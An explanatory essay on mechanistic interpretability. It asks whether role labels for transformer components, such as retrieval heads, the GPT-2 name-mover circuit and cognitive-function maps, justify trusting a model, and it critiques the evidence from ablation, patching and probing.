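# Do functional taxonomies of model components justify trusting a system?

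## What the labels are and what trusting a system means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks and translates them into procedures a person can follow. In much of this work, a researcher picks out one component of a network, works out what it seems to do and gives it a role label, such as "retrieval head" or "syntax head". A functional taxonomy is a scheme that sorts a model's components into a small number of these named roles.

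People who build such schemes often say that the schemes make AI systems safer or more trustworthy. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write that the field's primary goal is to "enhance AI safety and foster trust". They start from the premise that a network's internal components adopt specific roles after training. Getting from that premise to that goal takes several steps, some of which are easy to skip.

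### The parts of a transformer

The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all use an architecture called the transformer. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. Layer after layer updates these vectors, and from the last one the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has two sublayers, an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at one position as a plain sum:

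new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every component takes the current total as input and adds its output to it. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), components in different layers can affect one another only through this stream. Because the total is a sum, an investigator can remove one term and leave the others, which makes it natural to talk about parts. The summing also means that a component late in the network works on a blend of everything before it.

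An attention head moves information between positions. For the position it is updating, a head in a language model computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one. The weights add up to one. The head then takes a mix of the content at those positions, in proportion to the weights, and adds it to the current vector. The standard formula for the mix is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three different linear transformations of the vectors and d is the length of a key. Queries and keys together set the weights, and the values hold the content to move. A picture of the weights for one input is an attention map. Each layer runs many heads side by side: Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model, has 1,024 of them, by the count in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026).

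The feed-forward sublayer (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position independently. It usually consists of two linear transformations with a simple nonlinear function in between. A neuron is one unit in the middle of this sublayer, with a single activation value at each position.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

Researchers intervene on a component to find out whether it matters. In ablation, they switch it off and measure how much worse the model performs. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which lowers the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). Testing every attention head this way takes one evaluation of the model per head.

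Activation patching replaces activations instead of removing them, as ablation does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, gives an example with three runs. On "The Eiffel Tower is in" the model answers "Paris", and on "The Colosseum is in" it answers "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in that context, to produce the Eiffel Tower answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information is elsewhere. Researchers normally repeat this over many layers, positions and prompt pairs.

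A large drop in performance after ablation is evidence that the model relied on a component for some task. A shift in output after patching is evidence about which distinction between two chosen prompts the component carries. Researchers have to interpret these results to choose a label such as "retrieval", because neither procedure produces one.

### From three head types to cognitive maps

In an early scheme, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, sorted the important heads of translation models into positional, syntactic and rare-word heads, according to the words each one attended to. Later work named heads for the steps they perform in a task. The best-known case, which *HydraHead* (2026) calls the canonical worked example, is an analysis of the small language model GPT-2 that assigned 26 heads to seven classes for a single task, working out which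 of two people's names ends a sentence.

By 2024 researchers had named enough attention heads to need a way of classifying them. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the literature and groups the heads into four stages taken from cognitive science models of human problem solving.

| Stage | What happens in it | Some of the heads placed there |
|---|---|---|
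| Knowledge Recalling | Facts stored in the model's weights enter the residual stream | Memory Head; Negative Head, which leans towards "no" in yes-or-no tasks |
| In-Context Identification | Heads pick out structure, grammar and meaning in the prompt | Retrieval Head, which locates particular tokens in long texts; Duplicate Head; Syntactic Head |
| Latent Reasoning | Heads combine the gathered information | Induction Head, which after seeing A followed by B predicts B when A comes round again; Truthfulness Head |
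| Expression Preparation | Heads turn the result into output | Amplification Head; Coherence Head, which keeps the answer in the user's language |

The survey's main illustration is the same GPT-2 task. A sentence mentions Mary and John, mentions John again, and stops after "bought flowers for", so the right next word is "Mary". In the survey's account, a Subject Head and a Relation Head first focus on "Mary" and "bought flowers for", which triggers recall that the answer should be a person's name. A Duplicate Head detects that "John" is repeated, and a Name Mover Head copies both names to the final position. A Previous Head and an Induction Head then attend to "John", an Inhibition Head lowers the score of "John", and an Amplification Head raises the score of "Mary".

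Different groups found these heads in different models, from the Llama and GPT series to two-layer toy transformers. The Amplification Head that completes the Mary sentence first appears in the survey as a finding about multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues also report that the known heads are concentrated in the two middle stages, and that a model can return to an earlier stage deep in the network. Their scheme is better read as a way to organise the literature than as a description of any one system.

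Later schemes rely more on the comparison with minds and brains. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, assigned heads to eight cognitive functions ranging from retrieval to decision-making. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in Space*, used a similar list of eight for models that take images as well as text, including spatial perception and relational reasoning. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, labelled groups of features instead of heads or neurons. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for one concept, and they found the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features. They grouped the features into 270 "parcels", gave each parcel a cognitive function, and linked failures such as hallucination and sycophancy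 to distinct disruptions among the parcels. They chose 270 by scoring groupings of 10 to 300 parcels, partly on the quality of the resulting descriptions, so the number of roles depends partly on the scoring rule.

The strongest recent evidence for a scheme of this sort comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning) and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers estimated every neuron's causal contribution and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered version of the problem and measured performance on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains.

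The gap is large and appeared in all six models, but its size varies by domain. Disabling the formal reasoning neurons lowered performance by 32.0% within their domain and 3.0% outside it. For social reasoning neurons, the figures were 7.9% and 2.0%, so "social reasoning neuron" is a much weaker description than "formal reasoning neuron". As a check, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks. They found only a broad split between language and everything else, which counts against the idea that the method would find four domains in any model.

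The names have come to imply broader claims over these seven years. Calling a head "positional" is a narrow claim that anyone can check by counting how often the head attends to the neighbouring word. The label "decision-making" makes a claim about what a component contributes to the whole computation, and it uses a word for something people do. A reader who hears that a model has parts for truthfulness, reasoning and decision-making has already begun to form an opinion about whether to rely on it.

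### From attention maps to trustworthy AI: a specimen

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, Bahador (2025) argues from labels to trust in a few pages, so the study is a convenient example of a common argument. Its subtitle describes the goal as decoding attention heads "for Transparent and Trustworthy AI".

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Bahador fine-tuned one on 100,000 synthetic spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Each contained a chirp, a signal that sweeps from one frequency to another, and the model had to output the chirp's start time, start frequency and end frequency. Bahador kept scientific plot elements such as titles, axis labels and colour bars in the images to see how the model's parts responded to irrelevant material.

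Bahador assigned the labels by laying each head's attention map over the input image and inspecting the result. Certain heads in layer 4 and in layers 6 to 11 attended only to the chirp, and Bahador called these monosemantic, meaning that they have a single role. Thirteen heads in the first four layers also looked monosemantic, but for things irrelevant to the task. Bahador labelled head 1 in layer 1 a text detector, head 5 in the same layer a colour-bar detector, and others detectors of particular edges and corners. Head 12 in layer 12 spread its attention over several irrelevant regions, so Bahador called it polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated roles.

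Separately, Bahador ablated each of the model's 144 heads (12 layers of 12) in turn, setting its query, key and value weights to zero and recomputing the mean squared error of the predictions. Removing a head from the first three layers raised the error by 0.11% on average, while removing one from layer 6 raised it by 0.34%. Bahador reads the threefold difference as a sign that the deeper heads matter more to the task, and concludes that the work "advanced safer, more transparent AI".

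Bahador presents the method as a debugging aid, and it can be useful as one. If a model has a head that tracks axis labels, for example, a developer has a reason to check whether those labels leak into the predictions. Bahador also acknowledges an ambiguity in the early layers, where a small effect might mean that a head's features are unimportant or that other heads compensate for its absence.

But the ablations don't test the labels. An increase of 0.34% shows roughly how much one head matters on these images, and it's a very small amount even in layer 6. It doesn't show that the head's job is to find chirps. That claim rests on the attention maps, and Kadem and Zheng treat such maps as a source of hypotheses that still need a causal test. No experiment tests the final step from a set of labelled heads to a safer system, and Bahador doesn't say for whom or for what use the system would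 be safer.

### Trust, trustworthiness and warrant

That omission matters because trusting an AI model, as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define it in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, means trusting it to keep to some contract. They argue that any discussion of trust has to make the contract explicit. The contract might be accuracy on a certain kind of case, equal treatment of different groups, or the protection of private data. It also includes a context. For example, a medical classifier can keep its contract on samples that resemble its training data and break it on samples with unusual features.

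Three definitions follow from this.

- A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract. This is a property of the model, whatever anybody thinks of it.
- A person trusts the model with respect to the contract if the person believes it to be trustworthy in that sense and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Where the person sees no risk there is no trust. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score trusts it only if a wrong score would hurt and the officer knows that the score could be wrong.
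- The trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness is what causes it.

We can test whether trust meets the causal condition by imagining that someone secretly made the model worse at keeping the contract. Warranted trust would fall. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Expensive projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right. But making the predictions worse would change neither the interface nor the user's trust, so that trust is unwarranted even if nothing ever goes wrong.

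Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust rests on behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust rests on the reasoning process, as when a doctor backs up a claim with respectable studies. It requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning process and that this process match what the user already regards as sound reasoning for the task. Role labels are relevant to intrinsic trust because they are supposed to show a user how the system arrives at its answers.

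Under these definitions, Bahador's model needs a contract such as "estimates the start time of a chirp to within a stated margin, on recordings from a stated source". The test is whether a reader would stay confident in the model if it got worse at this while its attention maps stayed as neat as before. If so, the maps were inspiring confidence in the same way as the polished interface.

### The inference in steps

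With a contract in place, the argument from labels to trust looks like this:

1. The component has the role. Head 1 in layer 1 really is a text detector, and would keep that name under closer study.
2. The labelled roles cover the behaviour. Whatever the system does that bears on the contract, the named components account for it, and the unnamed ones don't do much of the work.
3. The roles hold on new inputs. A head that finds chirps in synthetic spectrograms also finds them in whatever recordings the system meets in use.
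4. The roles hold when parts interact. What a head does when researchers study it alone is what it does in company, and other heads don't take over its job when it fails.
5. The behaviour that the roles describe is the behaviour that matters for safety. Knowing how the model locates a chirp helps only if mislocated chirps are the danger. If the danger is a confident answer on a recording that has no chirp in it, the labels are about something else.

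Therefore the user's trust that the system will keep the contract is warranted.

The argument needs all five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 33% for the whole argument. If a step fails, the user loses this reason for relying on the system, but the system may still be trustworthy, since a model can satisfy its contract even if every label on it is wrong.

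## How a component gets its label

The first step of that argument is that a component has the role its label names. Whether it does depends a good deal on how researchers chose the label. They have three main methods: scoring a head's attention pattern against a rule, training a classifier on the outputs of many heads, and swapping activations between prompts.

The evidence behind a component's label can support three kinds of claim. A correlational claim about a "retrieval head" is that its activity coincides with retrieval, for example that it attends to the words containing the answer. An importance claim is that the model gets worse at retrieval without the head. A mechanism claim is that the head performs a particular operation, such as copying the word it attends to into the output. The label is the same in all three cases, so a reader has to check how it was assigned to find out which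 claim the evidence supports.

### Scoring attention patterns

Voita and colleagues found their positional, syntactic and rare-word heads in the encoder of translation models, the half that processes the source sentence. They first ranked the encoder's 48 attention heads using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score of the model's top prediction backwards among the components that contributed to it. They then examined the attention maps of the highest-ranked heads and described each recurring pattern.

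- A head is positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice that position was the previous word or the next one.
- A head is syntactic if its largest weight tracks a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. The researchers found the relations with a parser and counted how often each head's largest weight linked two words in the relation. To earn the label, a head had to score at least 10% above a baseline that always guesses the relation's most common distance.
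- The rare-word head has no numerical cut-off. It sits in the first layer and points to the least frequent words. In a model trained on subtitles, it pointed to one of the two rarest words 83% of the time, counting only sentences with at least one fairly uncommon word.

The distance baseline matters because grammatically related words often stand next to each other. In one English–Russian model, the best attention head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. The best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 74% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. The adjective head's attention map might look convincingly grammatical, but a rule based only on distance would do almost as well.

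These criteria are clear and anyone can check them, but they support only a correlational claim about where the largest weight falls. They don't show what the rest of the network does with the result. Kadem and Zheng describe two sets of experiments from 2019 that show how wide this gap can be. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended words often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes caused catastrophic failures.

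To find out whether their labelled heads mattered, Voita and colleagues pruned the model. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and went on training with a penalty for open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. In the English–Russian model trained on the WMT translation dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads reduced BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 from about 30. In the subtitle model, removing 44 heads reduced it by 0.25. Pruning removed the specialised heads last. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads in every role the researchers had identified.

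That is evidence of importance, and it's better support than most attention-pattern labels have. But the encoder's weights kept changing during pruning, and Voita and colleagues saw some functions "drift" to other heads as heads were removed. Positional heads, for example, started to track syntax as well. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that if the surviving heads change a lot, they no longer correspond one to one with the originals, so findings about the pruned set may not apply to the heads that were first labeled.

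A head with a readable pattern can also contribute little to the model's performance. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reports a similar pruning experiment on a model that writes summaries. The researchers removed 34 of 64 heads without a large loss in performance, including a "location" head that they had found easy to interpret.

### A common ruler for attention patterns

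The rules for labelling heads vary from one group to the next. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) criticise the lack of standard scores and thresholds, and give examples. To find heads that attend to neighbouring words, Voita and colleagues used the 90% rule, while Kovaleva and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise the pattern in attention maps. For syntactic heads, Voita and colleagues required a 10% margin over the baseline, while Clark and colleagues looked for heads that beat it substantially, with no fixed margin. The same head could therefore be labelled syntactic in one study and left unlabelled in another, even if both studies applied their rules correctly.

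Pande and colleagues propose one score for every role. For each word they define a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with the role ought to attend to. The sieve for a local head contains the tokens within a short distance, and the sieve for a syntactic head contains the grammatically related ones. The score is a ratio:

sieve bias = average attention per token in the sieve / average attention per token in the whole input

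Suppose an input has 20 tokens, so the average attention per token is 0.05. If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to a sieve of two tokens, the average inside the sieve is 0.15 and the sieve bias is 3. A head with random weights would score about 1.

The researchers computed the score on 1,000 inputs for each head and role in BERT, an early language model with 144 heads. They assigned a role to a head if its mean score was significantly above 3 (p < 0.05). The significance test guards against averages inflated by a few outliers. Because they tested each role separately, a head could receive more than one.

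Pande and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 partly by judgement and partly from the data. The mean score over all heads, roles and inputs was about 2.8, and 3 is the next whole number. They also note that only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, and take this clean split as support for the choice. This is weak support because 1,000 inputs give a quite precise estimate of the mean, so many other thresholds would probably have split the heads just as cleanly, into different groups. They concede that the threshold is subjective. Their real gain is that "local" and "syntactic" now refer to the same degree of attentive bias, although the claim remains correlational.

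### Training a probe and attributing its decisions

Attention patterns help little in assigning a label such as "inference", because there are no particular words that a component should attend to. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma and colleagues started from examples of each function instead. They sampled 750 questions from five reasoning benchmarks and had GPT-4o split each into subquestions and tag each subquestion with one of eight cognitive functions. Human annotators corrected tags and discarded incoherent cases, which left 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions. One question is about a newspaper subscription that normally costs $80 and comes with a 45% discount. Finding the normal price in the question is tagged as retrieval, and working out the discount in dollars is tagged as mathematical calculation.

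Six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families then answered the subquestions. For each answer, Ma and colleagues had another model pick the five most informative tokens, and they averaged each head's output over those tokens. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the function tag from the averages of all the heads. On test subquestions, the probe was right 75% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

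A probe that succeeds shows that the heads' outputs, taken together, contain information about which kind of subquestion the model is answering. To divide the credit among the heads, Ma and colleagues used a method called gradient times activation:

importance of head j for function c = average of (∂ŷ_c / ∂x_j) · x_j

Here x_j is the output of head j and ŷ_c is the probe's score for function c. The gradient ∂ŷ_c / ∂x_j measures how quickly the score changes as the head's output changes. Multiplying the gradient by the head's output estimates how much the head added to the score. This estimate would be exact if the probe were purely linear, but it is approximate because the probe has a hidden layer.

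At this stage the label is still correlational, because the score ŷ_c comes from the probe and not from the language model. A head with high importance for calculation is one that the probe relied on to recognise calculation subquestions. The answers to these subquestions are often bare numbers ("36" in the subscription example), so a head whose output differs for digits could help the probe without helping the model calculate.

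The number of labelled heads depends on where the researchers cut the ranking. Ma and colleagues mostly cut at the "elbow", the point where the curve of sorted scores flattens. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this gave 118 retrieval heads, 59 calculation heads and 139 inference heads. Inference had 13.6% of all heads under the elbow rule, the second most of any function, but only 3.42%, the fewest, under a fixed cut-off of 0.01. The same scores can therefore make inference look concentrated in a few heads or spread over many, depending on the cut-off.

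### Masking the labelled heads

Ma and colleagues then tested the labelled heads by masking them, or multiplying their outputs by a factor close to zero. For comparison, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen heads. They measured the disruption using "accuracy" and COMET. "Accuracy" is the share of answers that stayed close in wording or meaning to the model's unmasked answers, so it measures stability rather than correctness. COMET is a learned similarity score from machine translation. Lower scores on either measure mean more disruption.

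Retrieval accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B was 8.24% after masking its 118 retrieval heads, against 84.71% after masking the same number of random heads. This is strong evidence that the retrieval heads are important as a set, because the number of heads masked can't explain the difference. It doesn't show that each head is important, since an individual head could contribute nothing without changing the result.

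The comparison with random heads also doesn't test whether "retrieval" is the right name. If it is, masking these heads should damage retrieval more than it damages other functions. Ma and colleagues checked this in two models for retrieval and knowledge recall, which means drawing on facts stored in the model's weights.

| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval accuracy | Retrieval COMET | Recall accuracy | Recall COMET |
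|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 84.71 | 90.83 | 83.84 | 87.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "retrieval" | 8.24 | 44.96 | 33.33 | 72.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "recall" | 75.29 | 86.79 | 38.38 | 56.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | random | 75.29 | 92.81 | 53.54 | 89.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | "retrieval" | 38.24 | 59.19 | 57.58 | 79.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | "recall" | 71.18 | 83.31 | 30.30 | 64.81 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that masking the matching heads does significantly more damage, which is true in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is recall accuracy in Llama, which was 33.33% after masking the "retrieval" heads and 38.38% after masking the "recall" heads. By that measure, the retrieval heads could equally be labeled "recall". But masking the recall heads did more damage to the COMET score, which fell to 56.93, compared with 72.05 for the retrieval heads. The two measures may differ because accuracy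 only counts answers that cross a similarity threshold, so moderate damage to many answers can lower it more than severe damage to fewer.

The labels fit Qwen3-8B better. Masking the retrieval heads left recall accuracy at 57.58%, slightly higher than masking random heads did, while masking the recall heads reduced it to 30.30%.

Another experiment suggests that "retrieval" may be too narrow a name for the Llama heads. When Ma and colleagues suppressed them throughout a chain of subquestions, accuracy on the later calculation, inference, logic and decision steps fell to zero. They interpret this as a hierarchy in which higher functions build on lower ones. The same drop would occur if the model simply needed these heads to read the prompt.

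For some combinations of model and function, even the importance claim fails. These are the cases in which masking the labelled heads did no more damage than masking random ones:

| Model and function | Measure | Labelled heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, calculation | accuracy | 80.10 | 69.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, logical reasoning | accuracy | 21.88 | 20.31 |
| Yi-1.5-6B, knowledge recall | accuracy | 41.41 | 38.38 |
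| Yi-1.5-6B, calculation | accuracy | 43.78 | 43.78 |
| Yi-1.5-6B, calculation | COMET | 76.64 | 73.33 |

In the last model, the probe is almost the only evidence for the "calculation" label. Two of the four combinations involve calculation, which fits the researchers' remark that some functions are spread more broadly across the model.

The "calculation" label has better support when the measure is correct answers. Masking the calculation heads cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on 100 school maths problems from 82 to 38, though Ma and colleagues give no figure for masking random heads here. They also pushed heads' outputs in the direction associated with correct answers. This raised the score from 82 to 84 whether they did it to the calculation heads or the "semantic understanding" heads. In Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 91 to 92 with the calculation heads and to 93 with the semantic understanding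 heads. A developer could use either set to gain a point or two, but gains this small can't show that the two labels describe different jobs.

In *Attention in Space*, Ma and colleagues later applied the method to models that take images as well as text, with two changes that address weaknesses of the earlier study. A subquestion can now have several function tags, and the probe uses a model's head outputs only where the model answered correctly, but the importance scores still come from the probe.

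### Tracing a circuit in GPT-2

To explain how an important component works, researchers have to find out what it passes on and which other components use it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) for the name task introduced earlier, using GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Their version of the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". This averaged 3.56 across 100,000 generated sentences, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

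A person could solve the task by listing the names (Mary, John, John), dropping the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps. They mainly used path patching, which tests a single route from one head (the sender) to a later point in the network (the receiver).

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
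2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered prompt. Record what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

A large fall means that the sender supplies the receiver with information about the names that the model needs for its answer. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, repeating the procedure for every head and averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

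They first took the final output as the receiver. Patching any of three late heads caused a large fall. At the last word of the prompt, these heads gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To check, the researchers passed names directly through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

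Next they asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary", using the name movers' queries as the receiver. They found four heads that attend to the second "John". Patching these heads shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". They called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. Tracing one step further back, they found heads that detect the repetition of "John". The table lists all 26 heads of the circuit.

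| Class | Heads | What they do on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Give a similar signal, but by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
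| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly idle, but take over the copying if someone knocks out the name movers |

The researchers set no formal threshold for most of these classes. They picked the heads whose effects stood out, and for the backup heads they used a minimum effect of 2%, which they call arbitrary.

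The best evidence for a mechanism concerns the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads transmit two signals about "John", the name itself and the position where it first occurred. They built prompts in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name, and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run. The results fit a simple formula with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

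logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when the name is unrelated. Inverting both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The researchers knew enough about what the heads transmit to reverse the answer, whereas breaking an important component would normally make a model worse in some unspecified way.

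Not all 26 labels have this much support. Wang and colleagues write that they omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated sequences. In this circuit, their output instead works as a pointer to the first "John", and the researchers did not investigate how this comes about. The name therefore describes these heads' general behavior on repeated text better than their role in this task.

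### Testing the circuit as a whole

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the 26 heads explain the model's performance. They used three criteria, which other researchers have since taken up.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model. Mean ablation replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts with unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

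A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. A faithful circuit can be incomplete, because if a model has two parallel mechanisms for the same job, either one will look sufficient on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore knocked out the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model, and compared how much performance dropped. If the circuit is complete, the drops should be equal whichever set they remove. Random sets and entire classes of heads gave small gaps, but when the researchers searched for the worst sets one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes. The researchers acknowledge that the circuit fails this test, and they could not say what was missing from it.

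Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a situation in which removing it makes a difference, and they always found one where the removal changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The circuit therefore meets the criterion, though 1% is a low threshold.

Judging by faithfulness alone can favor a less complete explanation. A simpler circuit, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. But the simpler circuit did clearly worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

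*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses this circuit as a case study and finds that faithfulness scores also depend heavily on the method of ablation. One reason is that Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. They also left all the feed-forward layers running. When they knocked out every feed-forward layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads rely heavily on unlabeled parts of the model to reach 87%.

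Newer studies add a comparison with chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses criteria based on those of Wang and colleagues, and also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. This test is a sensible minimum, but a circuit can pass it and still leave out half of what the model uses.

Wang and colleagues also used their labels to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" there instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.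 On these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

### From evidence to wording

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts methods by the strongest causal evidence they can provide. Its codebook puts probes on the lowest rung, as observational evidence, and ablation and patching one rung higher, as evidence about the effects of particular interventions. It also lists common overstatements, such as claiming that a model "encodes" something because a probe succeeded, or that a component is "necessary" because of an ablation result. Ma and colleagues make the second kind of claim when they write that, where accuracy dropped to zero, the model "cannot execute the corresponding function" without the masked heads, although they had shown only that it didn't do so under one kind of masking.

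Ablation and path patching are both interventions, but the name mover label is more informative than the retrieval label because the researchers had to get more right to assign it. A masking test only requires performance to drop, whereas Wang and colleagues had to identify what a head receives, what it passes on and which wrong answer follows from tampering with it. Their causal claims still rest on assumptions, such as that the altered prompts differ from the originals only in the information about names. *Position* (2026), whose audit of ten interpretability papers includes the GPT-2 circuit, argues that researchers must disclose such assumptions when making causal claims.

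| Procedure | Kind of claim | What a good result establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-pattern score | Correlational | The head's attention falls on a certain kind of word at a stated rate | Whether the model needs the head |
| Probe with attribution | Correlational | Information about the function is present in the head's output | Whether the model uses that information |
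| Pruning or masking, compared with random heads | Importance | These heads, as a set, matter for this task | What each head does, and whether the name fits |
| Path patching with follow-up tests | Mechanism | The head does this step on prompts built from these templates | Whether it does the same step elsewhere |

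## How much of the system's behaviour the labels account for

A set of correct labels can still leave most of a model unexplained. The second step in the argument from labels to trust assumes otherwise: the named components account for whatever the system does that bears on its contract. Researchers who defend this step usually offer a percentage, which can be a share of any of four totals:

- the model's components, some of which have labels
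- the effect of a single component, part of which its label explains
- the model's performance, part of which survives when only the explained parts are left
- the inputs the model meets in use, for some of which the explanation works

How much the labels cover depends on what they are measured against. In the GPT-2 name circuit, 26 of the 144 heads have labels, or 18%. Those heads retain 87% of the model's performance on their task, but they account for almost none of its behaviour on ordinary text, where sentences like the one about Mary and John are rare.

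### What a label can leave unexplained

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, labelled every attention head in a small language model with two layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward sublayers. They mainly wanted to know how heads come to differ during training, and they needed a classification to compare their measurements with.

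They built it by mean-ablating one head at a time and finding the 1,000 tokens, in 100,000 text samples, where the model's predictions worsened most. A program then checked each token against four patterns in a fixed order and stopped at the first match.

1. An induction pattern repeats a sequence from earlier in the text.
2. A Dyck pattern closes something that an earlier token opened, such as a bracket, a quotation or a "neither" that needs its "nor".
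3. A skip n-gram is a familiar combination with a gap in it, such as "prevent ... from".
4. An n-gram is a familiar run of tokens. Any run counted if it turned up at least twice among the tokens under study.

The researchers named each head after its most frequent pattern, however low the frequency, except for a few heads that they identified separately. In their hypothetical example, a head with 30% Dyck patterns, 10% skip n-grams, 20% n-grams and 40% unexplained tokens is a Dyck head. Among the real heads with "Dyck" in their label, Dyck patterns matched 98% of the tokens for one, 43.2% for another and 23.4% for a third. Skip n-grams also matched 32.6% of the tokens for the head at 43.2%, so a somewhat different list of patterns could have given it another name.

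Wang, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that a missing pattern might explain the leftover tokens, and inspected these by hand. For the head at 23.4%, they found many brackets the program had missed and some cases that resembled brackets, such as capitalised text between wide spaces. Most of the rest seemed to be skip n-grams. This makes the label more reasonable than it looks from the raw figure, although people who already suspect they are looking at a bracket head may be generous about what resembles a bracket.

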